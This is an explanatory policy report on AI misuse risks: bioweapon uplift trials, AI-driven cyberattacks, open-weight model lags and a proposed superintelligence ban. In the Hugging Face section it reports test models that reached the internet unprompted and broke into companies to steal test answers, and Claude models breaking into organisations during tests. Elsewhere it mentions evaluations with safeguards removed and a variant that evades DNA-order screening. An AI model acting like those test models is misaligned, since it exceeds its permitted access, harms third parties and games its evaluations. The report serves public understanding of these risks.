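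The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The US would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

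The ban may cover more than superintelligence. The press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", but the definition in the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president said that its new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Courts or the agency might therefore have to decide whether the ban covers models already on sale.

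The summary has no separate rule for open weights, but the definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. The agency could supervise the destruction only of weights that a company still controlled. Danielms may be right that a pause doesn't require banning today's open-weight models, but enforcing a permanent ban would require that nobody had published or stolen the weights of a model that reached the forbidden level.

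### Why weaker models can still be dangerous

The main reply to this view is that misuse doesn't require the strongest model. Open-weight models are behind, which is decisive in a race to automate AI research, but someone trying to make a weapon needs only a model that is good enough. Casper cites sexual deepfakes, including images of children, as one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm, and offenders there favour open models.

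Progress at the frontier doesn't make an older model harmless either. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that some abilities, especially in biology, will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are now, while the safeguards on today's models will be trivial to bypass by then. Better defences could reduce the danger, but a pause in frontier development wouldn't remove it. If open-weight developers in other countries kept working during an American pause, they could catch up with the models that existed when it began.

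The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticises forecasters for assuming that one or two companies' closed models will cause nearly all of AI's major effects. A related post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, objects that Amodei relies on training Claude to follow a written set of principles, which would offer little protection in an open-weight model. Other people could therefore still misuse published models even if Anthropic learned to control its own.

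A government could limit automated AI research and still require tests before anyone published a dangerous model. The two policies compete mainly for political attention, and Astral Codex Ten's author would rather not spend political capital on banning open weights now. That choice is easier to defend if AI research is about to speed up sharply and open-weight models still give attackers little help with weapons or cyberattacks.

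## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

Most warnings about catastrophic misuse mention biological weapons, because a contagious disease could spread far beyond where someone released it. How much a model adds to this danger depends on its uplift, meaning how much more it helps people than search engines, textbooks and videos do. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they estimate uplift using written tests, conversations with experts, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. Current models outscore specialists on many written tests, but there is much less evidence that they help beginners with laboratory work.

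### How researchers measure uplift

Knowledge tests are the cheapest method, and models do very well on them. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its set of 322 questions about practical virology before the model's release. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, which was better than every specialist who had taken the test. The UK AI Security Institute had found much the same in 2025 with its own questions on troubleshooting failed biology experiments, where PhD-level experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%.

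A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but an untrained person still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice. A low score can also mislead, because a model may know the answer and refuse to give it. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. Testers therefore have to remove the refusals before they can judge how dangerous a released copy would be.

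In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as a determined user might. Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours testing two versions of GPT-5.5. The model usually recognised risky requests and kept to general advice, though it sometimes refused and then gave part of the answer. SecureBio concluded that this caution probably limits the help a novice would get, but that an experienced person might still benefit when planning research. Red-teaming can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it can't measure uplift because nobody attempts the same work without the model for comparison.

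Planning studies add a comparison with people who have only the internet. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists no such study for the six other than Anthropic, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which publish model weights.

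To measure AI's effect on planning, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for producing a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The Institute checked selected protocols in a laboratory, but the people who wrote them didn't have to carry them out.

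The first studies of this kind are now mainly of historical interest because they used models far weaker than today's. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues gave people at a hackathon two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and asked them to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus. The ordinary version mostly refused, while a version with its refusals trained away gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody did the exercise with the internet alone, so the researchers couldn't measure uplift. In 2024 the research organisation RAND included an internet-only group and found no statistically significant difference between the groups' attack plans, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*.

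### The dispute about hands-on skill

Only a laboratory trial can show whether people manage to do what a model tells them. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Models are also most useful to "people who know what to ask for", as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts it, and beginners often don't know what to ask for.

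Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where living material can die or become contaminated.

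### The 2025 laboratory trial

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, but their only laboratory training was in safety. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

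The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. They mainly measured whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

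| Outcome | AI group's success rate minus internet group's | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells (core) | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
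| Measuring a quantity of RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference. P is the probability of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

The interval for the core tasks is very wide. It runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold, from 6.6% to about 17%. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' totals equal.

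AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers looked at several outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons and used a one-sided test, which makes a benefit easier to detect. Excluding people who attended fewer sessions also removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

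Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. Mid-2025 models seem to have given these beginners modest help and probably didn't make them several times more successful at a typical task.

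The participants' records show that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, which may explain why the help was modest. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but took about as long to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

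The UK AI Security Institute reports more worrying results from its own laboratory studies. It says that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Their trial is better evidence, because the Institute gives no success rates and no results from people without AI, and the link it reports might arise because keen participants both use a model more and work harder.

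### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. A panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual success rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

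METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that the result still surprised most of the experts and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. The result also gives some support to Brent and McKelvey, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no AI. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

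The models in the trial are now well over a year old, but higher scores on knowledge tests since then don't prove that a beginner would do better today. One of them, OpenAI's o3, already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and its users still struggled. Improvement on the specific failures seen in the trial would be better evidence. Hong and colleagues say that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on three tasks that combine biology with software. These results suggest that the computer-based part of the work has become easier, but they don't show how much better people would do in the laboratory.

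People may also have become better at using AI since the trial. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, even though many laboratory problems are visible. An attacker with months to practise, or with better software built around a model, might get more help from it.

In other respects the trial was easier than real weapons work. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of available materials and no need for secrecy. They worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them. Even a large effect in the trial therefore wouldn't have meant that a beginner could make a weapon.

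A model might help trained people more than the beginners, because trained people can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills the beginners lacked. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes attempts by trained people to get this help. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, calls the attempts "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Earlier examples had mostly come from research settings. The attempts show that people with training and state support want this help, but not how much they gained from it.

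### What developers have decided

Developers have had to act before the evidence was clear. Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop weapons. It called the step "precautionary and provisional". In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) quote that description before asking whether such evaluations measure the real danger.

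Anthropic's protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that later search for attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic also pays people who report weaknesses, and exempts some users from the filters after checking who they are. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" level for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

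Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known types of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats several recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1.

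Anthropic has found the higher threshold harder to judge. In spring 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold, partly because the model made overly complicated plans and couldn't reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones, according to the third-party notes *CB Threat Models*. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment". It said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could still significantly help well-resourced attackers.

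In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's verdict depended heavily on labor-intensive tests. These can capture more than a list of questions can, but they are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for outsiders to check.

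SecureBio has reviewed the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety reports that SecureBio rated the current risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapon, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new ones. SecureBio rated the risk from new weapons higher even though they are harder to make. Its ratings are for a model that Anthropic hosts behind filters, so they don't necessarily apply to a published or stolen copy.

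Even a hosted model may lack some of its protections. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. No disaster is known to have resulted, but outside companies had vetted these contractors, so this is little reassurance about what would happen if anyone could use an unfiltered model.

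### What would settle it

A better trial would use current models with their refusals removed as well as their filters. SecureBio has done this kind of testing on a computer. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a "railfree" variant of OpenAI's model outperformed every earlier model on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Its method worked against certain screening systems but would be inconvenient for an attacker. To learn about open-weight models, researchers could give participants GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

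The next trial should also be larger or longer. If AI really doubles the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need more than 350 people in each group, by the standard formula, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If more time let 30% of the internet group finish, about 50 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. Longer tasks that join several stages would also test whether people can manage a whole project. But fewer people would finish them, so researchers would have to record partial progress too.

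Trials with trained teams matter at least as much as trials with beginners, given who Anthropic says has been trying to use its models. METR expects them to be considerably harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. If trained teams with AI got no further than similar teams without it, that would be much more reassuring than another null result with beginners.

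Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the leading written tests, but it took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about every six months and continuing to use quicker tests for each new model. It says this plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so a developer that publishes weights would need the result of a trial before release.

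## Do AI cyber tools help attackers more than defenders?

Researchers can study hacking more directly than biological weapons work. They can build a practice network, tell a model to break into it and see what happens within hours or days, without endangering anyone. Criminals and spies also already use AI against real networks, and security agencies investigate the results. There is therefore more direct evidence about cyberattacks than about any other catastrophic threat from AI, and people on both sides of the debate over model weights cite it. Defenders have to find flaws in software before they can repair them, and attackers look for the same flaws, so a model that gets better at finding them helps both.

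### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

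Anthropic gave the model to a group of partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon to developers who might not restrict them, and it wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

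The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. The model was the first to complete an attack called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December, two newer OpenAI models had solved a harder network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

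| Practice network | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company; 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and its later version in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial equipment | The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
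| Zero Energy | A network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol always failed; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

The first two networks had no staff or software actively defending them, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so those results don't show that a model could defeat a well-defended company. Zero Energy is stronger evidence because its builders hadn't put in a route for the models to find. AISI tested the two Astra models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them, but they are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights.

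Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two skills that are often confused, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw). Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploit writing and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

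The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But the project also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. The clearest improvement was therefore in writing exploits, the skill attackers need most, although a working exploit also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real.

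Sceptics point out that nothing terrible happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI found comparable to Mythos Preview in April. Willison (2026) noted at the time that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Epoch AI replies that AISI's comparison held only for an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, so its uneventful release is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published equally capable weights.

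These skills are also hard to leave out of a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, a developer that publishes an excellent programming model will probably be publishing a good hacking model, whether or not it means to.

### Attacks in late 2026

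On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. Its makers had designed it for companies to test their own defences. The attackers ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models they had bought access to through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

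Attackers reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. On 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The NCSC doesn't think the attackers can do anything new. They exploit familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key, but their AI agents search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

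It is harder to say how much total harm has grown. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, the NCSC's experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. The warning of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later. Both statements can be true, because an attacker who uses a forgotten key doesn't need a software flaw, and some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The agency has published no count that would separate these explanations.

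Part of the rise came through closed models, and people who resell access to those models can replace banned accounts, as they did in the distillation campaigns. Nobody knows how many attackers used closed models rather than downloaded weights, so nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened if every capable model had stayed closed.

### More attacks and worse attacks

An increase in attacks doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a cheap AI agent can break into one organisation in a hundred. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can try 10,000 organisations and expect about 100 victims. A group that wants to black out a particular region has only a 1% chance of getting into that region's power company. It would then have to reach the equipment, cause damage that engineers can't quickly repair, and perhaps do the same elsewhere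 at the same time.

Attackers' motives also matter. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but probably not to change their goals. Most criminals want money, and states have to consider retaliation.

In a paper he discussed with Computer Weekly, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, describes cyberspace as a place of "harm, contestation, but not catastrophe to date". He attributes this partly to people normally being able to use advanced code for good as well as for harm, and he thinks AI puts that balance in question. For now, he worries most that powerful tools are reaching people who never had them before.

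Shared software could turn one intrusion into a much larger disaster. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. WannaCry hit hospitals that nobody had singled out, because they ran the same vulnerable software as other victims. A gang that only wants money could accidentally make vital services break down in the same way.

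The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack would be serious, but it might disable a water company's billing system for a week without interrupting the water supply. The attacks reported so far are much better evidence for more frequent and cheaper cybercrime than for mass deaths.

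### Why a flaw helps the attacker sooner

Attackers who find a software flaw can use it as soon as they have written an exploit. When a defender finds the same flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Each organisation that runs the software remains exposed until it has learned about the patch, tested it on its own systems and installed it. In the meantime, the patch can even help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

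An organisation is exposed for as long as attackers can use the flaw and it hasn't installed the patch:

**days exposed = date the organisation installs the patch − date an attacker has an exploit**

Suppose a security team reports a flaw on 1 March, an attacker independently develops an exploit on 10 March, and the maintainers publish a patch on 1 April. A bank that takes three days to install the patch is exposed for 25 days. A hospital that takes 90 days, because it has to check that its scanners and patient records will still work, is exposed for 112 days.

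If AI helps the maintainers publish the patch on 8 March, the bank's exposure falls from 25 days to one, but the hospital's falls only from 112 days to 88. Faster repair by software companies does little for organisations that are slow to install patches, including many of the services whose failure would do the most harm. The WannaCry attack, for example, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

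Some software avoids most of this delay. A company that runs its program on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, and many phones and browsers update themselves. But the makers of old industrial and medical equipment may no longer provide patches.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In the example above, a hospital that did so would cut its exposure from 112 days to about 22, a much larger reduction than it would get from a faster patch. It would also run a greater risk of a bad patch disrupting patient care.

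### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders have found many security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes this mostly to AI, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Because the total doubled while that percentage held steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026 from fewer than 700 the year before. The comparison is rough because investigators may not discover an attack until months later, which would make the 2026 figure too low. Many of the newly recorded flaws already have patches, so a longer list doesn't mean that software has become less safe. The percentage also gives every flaw the same weight, though attackers need only one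 good flaw in a widely used program.

Maintainers are fixing software flaws more slowly than AI is finding them. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. VulnCheck later counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% therefore had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, and some of the rest may turn out to be trivial.

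Other projects with enough staff can fix flaws quickly. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Smaller projects often depend on a few volunteers. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* describes official guidance that searching for flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. According to the guidance, most organisations would gain more from installing existing patches than from hunting for unknown flaws.

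### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open weights often cite an attack in which an open model helped the defenders. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, as the Center for AI Safety recounts. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their guardrails removed. Without being told to, the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They also broke into other companies, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days.

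The damage appears to have been limited. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

When closed models refused to help, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. The Next Web reports that Delangue concludes openness helps defenders on a much larger scale, since systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

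Delangue is right that a defender in the middle of an attack needs a model that will look at malicious code, but companies with closed models can also provide one. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its best models with fewer filters. Such a programme helps only organisations that have applied and qualified, ideally before they need it, whereas anyone can download an open model and keep it ready. Hugging Face is also an unusual defender, because it employs many AI engineers and was able to start using an open model during an emergency, which few hospitals could do.

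Papadatos's point fits the patching example, where the slowest organisations gain least from better tools. Keeping a model closed can give a hospital more time before attackers have the model, but it doesn't make the hospital install patches any faster, so the value of that time depends on whether the hospital uses it.

### Which side can use AI more freely

David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more for now. An attack has a clear measure of success, which suits AI agents, while defence often has none. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a defender's mistake can cut off a company's own staff or customers. Chismon wrote that some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence if both took down the company's systems. People therefore have to approve each important defensive action and answer for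 it.

The NCSC's annual review, published in November, nevertheless predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency warns that they will benefit from this advantage only with investment and discipline. The two positions are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders gain later, once organisations have rebuilt their systems and learned which decisions they can safely leave to AI. In a government trial, frontier models have already found hundreds of possible security problems in official networks.

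Security specialists disagree about how long attackers will keep their advantage. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Holley, writing about that work, argued that software contains a finite number of defects, so defenders can eventually remove them. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, accepts that this may happen one day but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term, because they have similar tools and will probably find the same flaws before most users have patches. He notes that Mozilla, unlike most software makers, had early access to Mythos.

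Rescorla also says that different researchers using AI are reporting the same flaws to maintainers. This overlap supports both arguments, because attackers may well find a flaw before defenders have fixed it, but each fix also removes a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found. Who searches first matters more as the overlap grows. If different searchers kept finding different flaws, patching a few thousand would hardly slow attackers down.

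Restricted access gives defenders that head start, and publishing equally capable weights ends it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on AISI's hacking tests. That gap is long enough for a large software company to scan and repair its main products, but probably too short for every hospital and water company to install the fixes. Rescorla also thinks open-weight models already in circulation can find and exploit flaws.

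AI could help more by rewriting weak code in safer programming languages. Many serious flaws come from older languages that let a program misuse the computer's memory, and newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Translating a large program used to cost too much. In 2026 developers used an Anthropic model to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in less than two weeks. But people can't carefully review so much new code that quickly, so Rescorla considers it an open question whether such rewrites make software safer.

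Experience with earlier hacking tools gives some reason for optimism about the longer run. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares current fears about AI to those of the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available. Attackers used them, but defenders also made them part of routine security testing. The commentary predicts that AI will follow this course after a period in which some organisations are exposed. However, the earlier tools needed a skilled person to direct them, while the models that solved Zero Energy worked without human help.

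### Data that would show who is gaining

Counts of flaws found can't settle the question, because both sides benefit from finding them. Better evidence would track what happens afterwards:

| Measurement | Sign that defenders are gaining | Sign that attackers are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the first exploit and the installation of a patch | The gap shrinks at hospitals and utilities as well as at banks | It shrinks only at well-funded organisations, or grows |
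| Repeated AI searches of the same software | Each search finds fewer serious flaws | New code adds flaws as fast as maintainers remove old ones |
| Successful intrusions per 1,000 organisations | The rate falls or stays level while attempts rise | The rate rises with the number of attempts |
| Hours for which hospitals, power and water companies lose service | The total falls or stays level | The total rises |
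| Practice networks with active, AI-assisted defenders | The defenders detect and stop the models | The models succeed anyway |

Governments would have to collect the intrusion figures under fixed reporting rules, since a new duty to report can raise the count even if attacks haven't increased. They could also run an experiment. If a health service can afford AI-assisted patching for only half of its hospitals in the first year, it could choose that half at random and compare break-ins and lost hours of care in the two halves.

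To inform decisions about releasing weights, investigators would also need to record which model each attacker used and how they got it. If most serious intrusions involve resold or stolen access to closed models, policing accounts on those models would help more than restricting the publication of weights. If attackers move to each new open-weight model within weeks of its release, and intrusions then rise at organisations that haven't finished patching, the case for delaying such releases would be much stronger.

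## How long open models take to match closed ones

Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, the capability lag determines how long defenders have before anyone can download an equally capable model and use it without safeguards. Most estimates made in 2026 put the lag between three and ten months.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models it had already tested. It first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience, such as a data analyst, could do 18 of the tasks, while 8 required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per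 attempt.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, since V4-Pro lagged by more than that on the simulated network.

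In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either a hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to other abilities, such as biology.

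The open models were much cheaper to use at their developers' listed prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
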